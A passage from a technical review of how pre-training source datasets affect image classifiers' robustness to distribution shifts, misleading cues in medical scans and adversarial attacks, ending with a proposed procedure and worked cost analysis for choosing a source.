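The LAION-2B model was the best before fine-tuning, but afterwards it was about 20 points behind the ImageNet-1K model. Unusual drawing styles were not the cause, because the LAION-2B model also lost accuracy when fine-tuned on 50,000 more ordinary ImageNet photographs. Its accuracy on ImageNet-V2, a newer set of similar photographs, fell from 75.6% to 59.4%, while the ImageNet-1K model's accuracy rose slightly.

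Among CLIP models with the same architecture (ViT-B/32), the loss grew from 7.3 points with 100 million pre-training images to 23.8 with 400 million and 33.0 with two billion. Models pre-trained with class labels did not collapse, but the largest labelled source had only 14 million images, so the study can't show whether labels would protect a model pre-trained on billions of images.

The collapse also depends heavily on the fine-tuning settings. The main results used the SGD optimizer with a learning rate of 0.001. With the AdamW optimizer and a learning rate of 0.00001, the LAION-2B model lost only 4.8 points, while the ImageNet-1K model gained 1.7. The researchers emphasise that LAION-2B and OpenAI still had the largest losses. But adding these changes to the starting accuracies gives 56.7% for LAION-2B and 44.4% for ImageNet-1K, so LAION-2B is much the better source for a user, to whom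 final accuracy matters more than the size of the loss. I read the study mainly as a warning about aggressive fine-tuning of CLIP models, especially on small target datasets.

The ImageNet-RIB finding is also compatible with the iWildCam results, because the two studies measure different things. The iWildCam study measures how well a newly learned task carries over to new cameras, while ImageNet-RIB measures how much of its earlier ability a model keeps.

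### Distance between datasets

The researchers also tested whether the distance between ImageNet-1K and the target predicts the damage. They used the optimal transport dataset distance, the lowest total cost of turning one dataset into the other:

distance = min over π of Σ π(a, b)·c(a, b).

Here π is a plan for how much of each image a in one dataset to match with each image b in the other. The cost c depends on how far apart the two images' features are and how different their classes are. Two datasets are therefore close if most images in one have counterparts in the other with similar features and classes.

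After full fine-tuning, accuracy on ImageNet-1K tended to be lower for more distant targets, with correlations from −0.64 to −0.77 for four sources. These correlations seem to be based on only five targets, because the researchers left out the synthetic datasets made from ImageNet images. With five points, the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of −0.67 is about −0.98 to 0.52. Distance also did not consistently predict accuracy on the shifted datasets.

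The researchers measured every distance from ImageNet-1K, so a given target has the same distance whether the model started from LAION-2B or ImageNet-21K. Even a reliable correlation would therefore not help anyone choose a source, because that requires the distance from each candidate source to the target.

### Misleading cues in medical scans

A model can also fail because it learned the wrong cue. If most scans with a tumour come from one hospital, a network may learn to recognise that hospital's scanner instead of the tumour. Its accuracy looks good until it receives scans from elsewhere. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* found that misleading correlations of this kind were harder to handle than other shifts, even when several of those other shifts were combined.

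In *Source Matters*, Juodelyte, Lu and colleagues (2024) compared ImageNet with RadImageNet, a dataset of medical images such as CT, MRI and ultrasound scans. They fine-tuned models to find lung masses in chest X-rays and CT scans. They added a misleading cue to some or all of the training images that showed a mass, then put it only on images without a mass at test time. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen image with a mass a higher score than a randomly chosen image without one, and is 0.5 for random guessing.

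In one CT experiment, the cue was denoising, a slight smoothing that people can't see. When denoising was unrelated to masses in the training data, the ImageNet model had an AUC of 0.70 and the RadImageNet model 0.83. When every training scan with a mass was denoised, these fell to 0.01 and 0.60. Given one scan with a mass and one without, the ImageNet model would then rank the scan with the mass higher only 1% of the time, and the RadImageNet model 60%. But models from the two sources did about equally well on test images where the cue appeared as it had in training, so an ordinary test set would not have revealed the problem.

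RadImageNet did not always protect the model from misleading cues. With a visible tag in the corner of the CT scan, AUC fell from 0.84 to 0.02 for ImageNet and to 0.22 for RadImageNet, both far worse than guessing. In X-rays, both models relied heavily on added noise, perhaps because RadImageNet contains no X-rays. With a more realistic cue, the patient's gender, RadImageNet's advantage was smaller but statistically significant, averaging 0.12.

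The results for models trained from scratch suggest that ImageNet pre-training doesn't cause the weakness. On the CT scans, these models did about as badly as the ImageNet models, so RadImageNet seems to reduce reliance on misleading cues more than ImageNet increases it. On the X-rays, the scratch models looked immune only because they tended to label every image negative. The RadImageNet models also trained for longer, 141 epochs on average against 72, which might explain some of the difference.

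Real medical datasets contain such cues that nobody added deliberately. In *Mask of truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) trained and tested an ImageNet-based network on chest X-rays with the lungs blacked out. The network still reached an AUC of 0.74 for pneumonia. Predicting pneumonia from the patient's sex, year of birth and the X-ray view gave an AUC of only 0.60.

The source dataset's similarity to the target seems to matter for the CT scans but not for iWildCam, plausibly because photographs of animals and of objects share lighting, textures and backgrounds, while CT scans have little in common with either. The kind of image may therefore matter more than its subject.

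### Both kinds of robustness in the same models

*Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) gives the most direct comparison, measuring both kinds of robustness in 326 ImageNet classifiers. Its adversarial score combines accuracy under FGSM and PGD, and its shift score combines accuracy on sketches, silhouettes and other altered images. Both scores are relative to clean accuracy, so the adversarial score is roughly one minus the decline ratio.

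| Models compared | Clean accuracy | Adversarial score | Shift score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers: ImageNet-1K → ImageNet-21K | 0.81 → 0.84 | 0.21 → 0.17 | 0.61 → 0.69 |
| Convolutional networks: ImageNet-1K → ImageNet-21K | 0.82 → 0.84 | 0.14 → 0.15 | 0.60 → 0.60 |
| Ordinary → vision-language | 0.81 → 0.74 | 0.18 → 0.10 | 0.56 → 1.00 |
| Ordinary → self-supervised, then fully fine-tuned | 0.81 → 0.84 | 0.16 → 0.24 | 0.58 → 0.73 |

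For transformers, the larger source improved robustness to shifts and reduced robustness to attacks. Multiplying the scores by clean accuracy gives the same pattern. Accuracy on shifted images rises from about 49% to 58%, and accuracy under attack falls from about 17% to 14%. The evidence for the adversarial drop is weak, since the drop meets only a lenient significance threshold (p < 0.2). Convolutional networks showed no such split, and self-supervised pre-training was associated with gains in both kinds of robustness. Across all 326 models, Hesse and colleagues found no significant correlation between the two.

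Liu and colleagues found that ImageNet-21K pre-training raised ViT-base's average performance on ten sets of unattacked images from 35.8% to 51.9%. It also improved ConvNeXt's performance on natural shifts, but its effect on adversarial robustness varied with the architecture.

Adversarial training doesn't reliably help with natural shifts either. It raised ConvNeXt-base's accuracy on sketches from 38.2% to 43.6%, but lowered it from 36.6% to 12.2% on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs chosen because an older network misclassified them. Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* that versions of CLIP fine-tuned to resist adversarial attacks also did worse than ordinary CLIP on ImageNet-A, and on photographs of objects with a misleading written label attached, such as a cat with a sign reading "dog".

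Li and colleagues found large differences between fine-tuning methods under adversarial attack, but nearly all the methods did about equally well on natural shifts. Only linear probing fell behind, with 61% accuracy on shifted images compared with 73% for full fine-tuning.

### Why the two can move in opposite directions

The weak-features model shows how the same source dataset could improve accuracy under natural shifts but reduce it under attack. Extra weak features lower accuracy under large attacks because the attacker pushes every feature against the label. If each feature instead shifts by the same amount but up or down at random, the shifts nearly cancel, and going from 2,500 features to 10,000 raises accuracy from 88% to 99%. Real shifts are less random than this, since fog changes a whole photograph at once, but they are not designed to make a particular model fail.

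A misleading cue works differently because it can be a single strong feature whose link to the label reverses when the model is used. Adding more weak features does not stop a model from relying on it, and neither does training against small perturbations if the cue is as visible as a tag in the corner of a scan. The trace left by invisible denoising is more like a non-robust feature, so adversarial pre-training might help with it, but nobody seems to have tested this.

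No study seems to have taken backbones that differ only in their source dataset, fine-tuned them on the same target, and tested them on natural shifts, misleading cues and strong attacks. The iWildCam networks would be a good place to start, because the number of images and the detail of the labels have already been varied separately. Running AutoAttack on them would show whether the changes that improved performance on new cameras also made the models more vulnerable to attack.

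## Published advice and a procedure for choosing a source

Researchers don't all agree on how to choose a source. Jiaming Zhang and colleagues, who ran the two-source experiment, offer no rule for picking the dataset. They write that the guideline "seems not that straightforward", because the source that gave higher accuracy also gave a less robust model. They make firmer recommendations about the backbone and the fine-tuning method.

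### What researchers recommend

| Recommendation | Source | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Use full fine-tuning and a larger backbone | Jiaming Zhang and colleagues | Seven targets, ResNets pre-trained on ImageNet, changes of half a level |
| Use a source that resembles the target | Yinghua Zhang and colleagues | Two digit sources, one target, FGSM only |
| Prefer a smaller adversarially pre-trained model to a larger ordinary one | Hua and colleagues | Two transformers, two targets, ε = 8/255 |
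| Use a large labelled source for long adversarial fine-tuning, and a robust backbone when compute is short | *A Guide to Robust Generalization* | 40 backbones, six small targets, one run per configuration |
| Test ImageNet models for misleading cues before using them on medical scans | Juodelyte and colleagues | X-rays and CT scans, four convolutional networks |
| Choose the backbone to suit the dataset | John and Behmanush | Three backbones, one source, attacks that seem to have gone wrong |

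Yinghua Zhang and colleagues report that a similar source is beneficial, but they don't advise choosing one. They explicitly warn that a malicious developer could publish a pre-trained model and later use it to attack the models that others fine-tune from it. John and Behmanush's advice is hard to dispute, but a user can't tell from it which backbone to try.

### Where the advice conflicts

The biggest disagreement is over whether a robust source model helps more than a large source dataset. Hua and colleagues prefer the robust model because CLIP, despite its much larger source dataset, was no more robust after adversarial fine-tuning than an ordinary ImageNet model. But in *A Guide to Robust Generalization*, the best adversarially pre-trained backbone ranked ninth after long fine-tuning, and all eight above it had source datasets larger than ImageNet-1k.

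The benchmark's researchers note that earlier work tested CLIP on attention-based networks, whereas their own good result for CLIP came from a convolutional one. But architecture can't be the whole explanation, because their CLIP version of ViT-base, which is attention-based, also outscored their adversarially pre-trained version, by 12.83 to 9.28 with TRADES and 8.55 to 7.74 with the standard adversarial loss.

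Perturbation size may matter more, since Hua and colleagues used an ε twice as large. In *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, an ordinary ConvNeXt fine-tuned adversarially on Cars had 69.6% clean accuracy with ε fixed at 4/255 but only 5.3% at 8/255. A user who needs robustness to larger perturbations therefore has more reason to start from a robust model.

Researchers also disagree about whether to pre-train with labels. The best backbone in *A Guide to Robust Generalization* was pre-trained with labels, but *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* favours some methods that don't use them. With linear probing, a backbone pre-trained by one such method, MoCoV3, averaged 80.5% clean accuracy and 40.3% under attack across the target datasets, compared with 74.6% and 31.2% for the backbone pre-trained with labels. MoCoV3's advantage shrank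 after full fine-tuning, and the second study used no adversarial training, so the two results may apply to different situations.

Larger backbones usually do better, but architecture can outweigh size. CoaT-tiny, a hybrid network with at most 10 million parameters, scored 15.83 in the benchmark, while ViT-base, with over 80 million, scored 12.50 with the same source and loss. Size helped adversarially pre-trained backbones less. Going from medium to large raised their average ranking score by 12%, compared with 43% for backbones with ordinary supervised pre-training.

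A source close to the target also has a drawback, because perturbations made on the public source model transfer more easily to the fine-tuned model. Such a source is a better choice when attackers cannot find out which backbone the user started from.

### A procedure for choosing

Nobody seems to have tested the following procedure as a whole. It is an inference from the published experiments.

1. State the threat. Decide how much an attacker can change an image, whether they can get the fine-tuned weights or only the public backbone, and how much an error costs. If every candidate later scores close to zero under attack, or close to its clean accuracy, ε is too large or too small to separate them.

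2. Shortlist several sources and keep a baseline. Include an ordinary ImageNet model, one from a larger labelled source, one with adversarial pre-training and, if possible, one whose images resemble the target. Train another model from scratch, adversarially if the others will be. If it matches their clean accuracy, as it did on CIFAR-10, pre-training adds little and may bring in weaknesses.

3. Keep the architecture, resolution and training recipe the same where possible. Otherwise the comparison can identify a better model but not a better source, which may be enough for a user who only needs one model. If the order of the sources changes with a new random seed, the difference is probably noise. If it changes with the architecture, the result applies only to that network.

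4. Screen the candidates by adversarial linear probing, preferably with TRADES. If all the ordinary backbones score near chance, the screen cannot rank them.

5. Fine-tune the finalists adversarially, raising ε gradually for ordinary backbones. Compare each one's clean accuracy with what ordinary fine-tuning gives. A loss of ten points is normal at ε = 4/255, but accuracy near chance, or no improvement for many epochs, means that the training has failed and the source may still be good.

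6. Attack the finalists with AutoAttack at several values of ε, and with perturbations made on the public source model. If the source model's classes differ from the target's, the perturbations can aim to disrupt its features instead. If these transferred perturbations do more damage than the white-box attack, or if accuracy doesn't fall as ε grows, the white-box attack is not working properly.

7. Report clean and robust accuracy together, at every ε tested. If a model that gives the same answer for every image would rank well, the measure is misleading.

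The benchmark supports using linear probing as a screen in step 4. Linear probing predicted the results of 50 epochs of full fine-tuning better than 5 epochs of full fine-tuning did, especially with TRADES. But a user who kept only the top eleven of the 80 combinations of backbone and loss after linear probing would have dropped ConvNeXt-base pre-trained on ImageNet-22k, which came first after long fine-tuning.

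Adversarial linear probing also favours adversarially pre-trained backbones. Hua and colleagues got less than 5% robust accuracy on both of their targets when they used it with ordinary backbones. It is therefore safer to screen the two groups separately and keep the best few from each.

Adversarial linear probing also takes a fair amount of compute. The attack still has to run through the whole backbone at every step, so freezing the weights probably saves little time per epoch. Using FGSM instead of PGD to generate the training perturbations saves more. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) found no significant difference between them when training the final layer. When the researchers then fine-tuned the whole network, PGD gave slightly more robust models but took more compute. If a model trained with FGSM resists FGSM but fails under PGD, it has only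 learned to resist the weaker attack.

Raising ε gradually in step 5 can also change which source performs best. On Aircraft, the CLIP version of ConvNeXt ranked last of six ordinary backbones with a fixed ε and first with a rising one.

Users working with medical scans should also test for misleading cues. Juodelyte and colleagues divide these into patient-level cues, such as sex or anatomy, and environment-level cues, such as tags, hospital equipment and image noise. If the AUC falls below 0.5 when the link between the cue and the disease is reversed, the model relies more on the cue than on the disease.

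### A worked decision on Pets

If attackers alter a share p of the inputs, the expected accuracy is

(1 − p) × clean accuracy + p × robust accuracy.

The table applies this to Jiaming Zhang and colleagues' results on Pets, measured with PGD-10 at ε = 0.5. The last three columns give expected accuracy.

| Source | Clean / robust (%) | p = 5% | p = 10% | p = 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (scratch) | 60.62 / 40.23 | 59.6 | 58.6 | 48.4 |
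| CIFAR-10 | 62.85 / 26.49 | 61.0 | 59.2 | 41.0 |
| 10 ImageNet animals | 75.91 / 17.03 | 73.0 | 70.0 | 40.6 |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 89.78 / 15.70 | 86.1 | 82.4 | 45.3 |
| ImageNet, adversarial pre-training | 86.02 / 75.44 | 85.5 | 85.0 | 79.7 |

Suppose that switching from one model to another loses L points of clean accuracy and gains G points of robust accuracy. The switch pays off when

p > L / (L + G).

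This gives the thresholds of 58% for switching from the ten animals to CIFAR-10 and 6% for switching from ordinary to adversarially pre-trained ImageNet.

On these figures, CIFAR-10 is never the best choice. Training from scratch beats it when p is above 14%, and the adversarially pre-trained ImageNet model beats both at every value of p. A user with access to all five would need to choose only between the two ImageNet models.

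If an error under attack costs c times as much as an ordinary error, the threshold becomes

p > L / (L + cG).

With c = 10, it falls from 58% to 12% for CIFAR-10 over the ten animals, and from 6% to 0.6% for the robust ImageNet model over the ordinary one.

### What a stronger attack would change

AutoAttack would probably greatly weaken the case for a poorer source. The researchers did not run it on the CIFAR-10 and animal models, but their AutoAttack results for the other two ordinary models raise the threshold for preferring scratch to ImageNet from 54% to 86%. If AutoAttack cut CIFAR-10's advantage over the ten animals to two points, that threshold would rise from 58% to about 87%. If it reversed the advantage, CIFAR-10 would be worse at every p.

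The case for adversarial pre-training is less sensitive. If AutoAttack halved the robust model's accuracy under attack to 37.7%, while the ordinary model kept its measured 1.04%, the threshold would rise only from 6% to 9%.

A larger perturbation could change this more. All these figures are for changes of half a level, and Hua and colleagues' adversarially pre-trained model kept almost no robustness at 8/255 after ordinary full fine-tuning. If both models have robust accuracy close to zero at the relevant ε, the one with higher clean accuracy is better for any p, unless the user also fine-tunes adversarially. Users should therefore measure the 6% threshold again before applying it to a real system.

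### Why p is hard to estimate

The formula treats p as a fixed rate, like the share of blurred photographs, but attackers respond to the model. They may leave it alone while attacks fail or bring no profit, then send thousands of altered images once they find a method that works. A low p in past logs is therefore weak evidence that p will stay low, particularly if successful attacks went unnoticed.

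Attackers can also choose which images to alter. Suppose each of ten pet photographs independently has a 75.44% chance of getting the right answer under attack. The chance that the model gets all ten right is

0.7544¹⁰ ≈ 6%.

An attacker who needs only one error would therefore succeed 94% of the time, even against the most robust model in the table. Average robust accuracy overstates the protection against such an attacker.

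A user can still calculate the threshold and judge whether p could plausibly exceed it. For a private photo album, p is clearly unlikely to exceed 58%. For a filter that blocks banned images, most of the relevant inputs may come from people trying to evade it, so it makes more sense to set a minimum clean accuracy and choose the most robust model that meets it.

### When the source data are undisclosed

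Many developers publish a model's weights but not its training data. OpenAI, for example, did not release its dataset of 400 million captioned images. Users can still fine-tune and attack such a model, because neither requires the source images. But they can't attribute the result to the dataset or check whether it contained their test images. Testing on photographs taken after the model's release avoids the second problem.

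The sensitivity score from Nern and colleagues is also useful because it needs only the backbone and some unlabelled images. They suggest comparing a backbone's scores on its source and target images, since a much higher target score is a warning against linear probing. A user without the source images could try public photographs instead, though nobody seems to have tested this. Raw scores depend on the scale of the features, so they are not directly comparable between backbones.

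A high score doesn't rule out the backbone. On Fashion-MNIST, Nern and colleagues' robust ImageNet model lost all its robust accuracy with linear probing, but kept 73.9% when they trained the final layer first and then the whole network. The same method reduced robust accuracy from 42.2% to 1.4% when they transferred a robust CIFAR-100 model to CIFAR-10, so users should test both methods.

A user who can only send images to a model and see its answers can't run white-box attacks. They can instead use an attack that needs only the model's scores, such as Square Attack, or transfer perturbations from public models. A model that passes these tests may still be vulnerable to someone who has its weights, including the developer.

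### Predicting robustness before training

No established method predicts the robustness of a fully fine-tuned model from the source dataset alone. Label sharpness can be computed from images and labels alone, but among natural datasets its correlation with attack damage was the opposite of what was expected. Measures of the distance between source and target usually require features from a pre-trained backbone, and their link to robustness is uncertain.

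A user can attack a pre-trained model on ImageNet to test its robustness, but after full fine-tuning the result is a good predictor only of robustness to universal perturbations. In *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, ImageNet robustness also failed to predict robustness in segmentation, the task of labelling every pixel. All eight backbones, even when frozen, lost between 73% and 78% of their segmentation performance under attack, regardless of how robust they were on ImageNet.

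Transferability estimation methods rank pre-trained models on a target without fine-tuning each one. *Feature Space Perturbation* (2025) improves these rankings by altering the models' features before scoring them. Despite the name, it aims to predict how well a model will perform on the target, not how well it will resist an adversarial attack. Comparing its rankings with AutoAttack results would show whether they also help in choosing a robust model.

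Researchers have also measured which parts of a source help or harm a target. *A Data-Based Perspective on Transfer Learning* (2022) describes training many models with random groups of ImageNet classes removed, then fine-tuning each one on the target. Removing groups is more informative than removing single classes because ImageNet has over 100 dog breeds, and losing one would hardly matter. The influence of a class C on the target can then be estimated as

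average accuracy with C in the source − average accuracy with C left out.

In *On the Role of the Source Dataset in Transfer Learning*, Khaddaj (2022) used this kind of analysis to find harmful source data. Removing it improved transfer from ImageNet to several targets. The method can also reveal misleading source examples and target images that have leaked into the source.

Replacing accuracy with robust accuracy in that formula would show which source classes make a fine-tuned model easier to fool. Nobody seems to have done this. The calculation requires pre-training many models, so it can't predict robustness before training, but researchers could do it once for a common source like ImageNet and publish the results for others to use.
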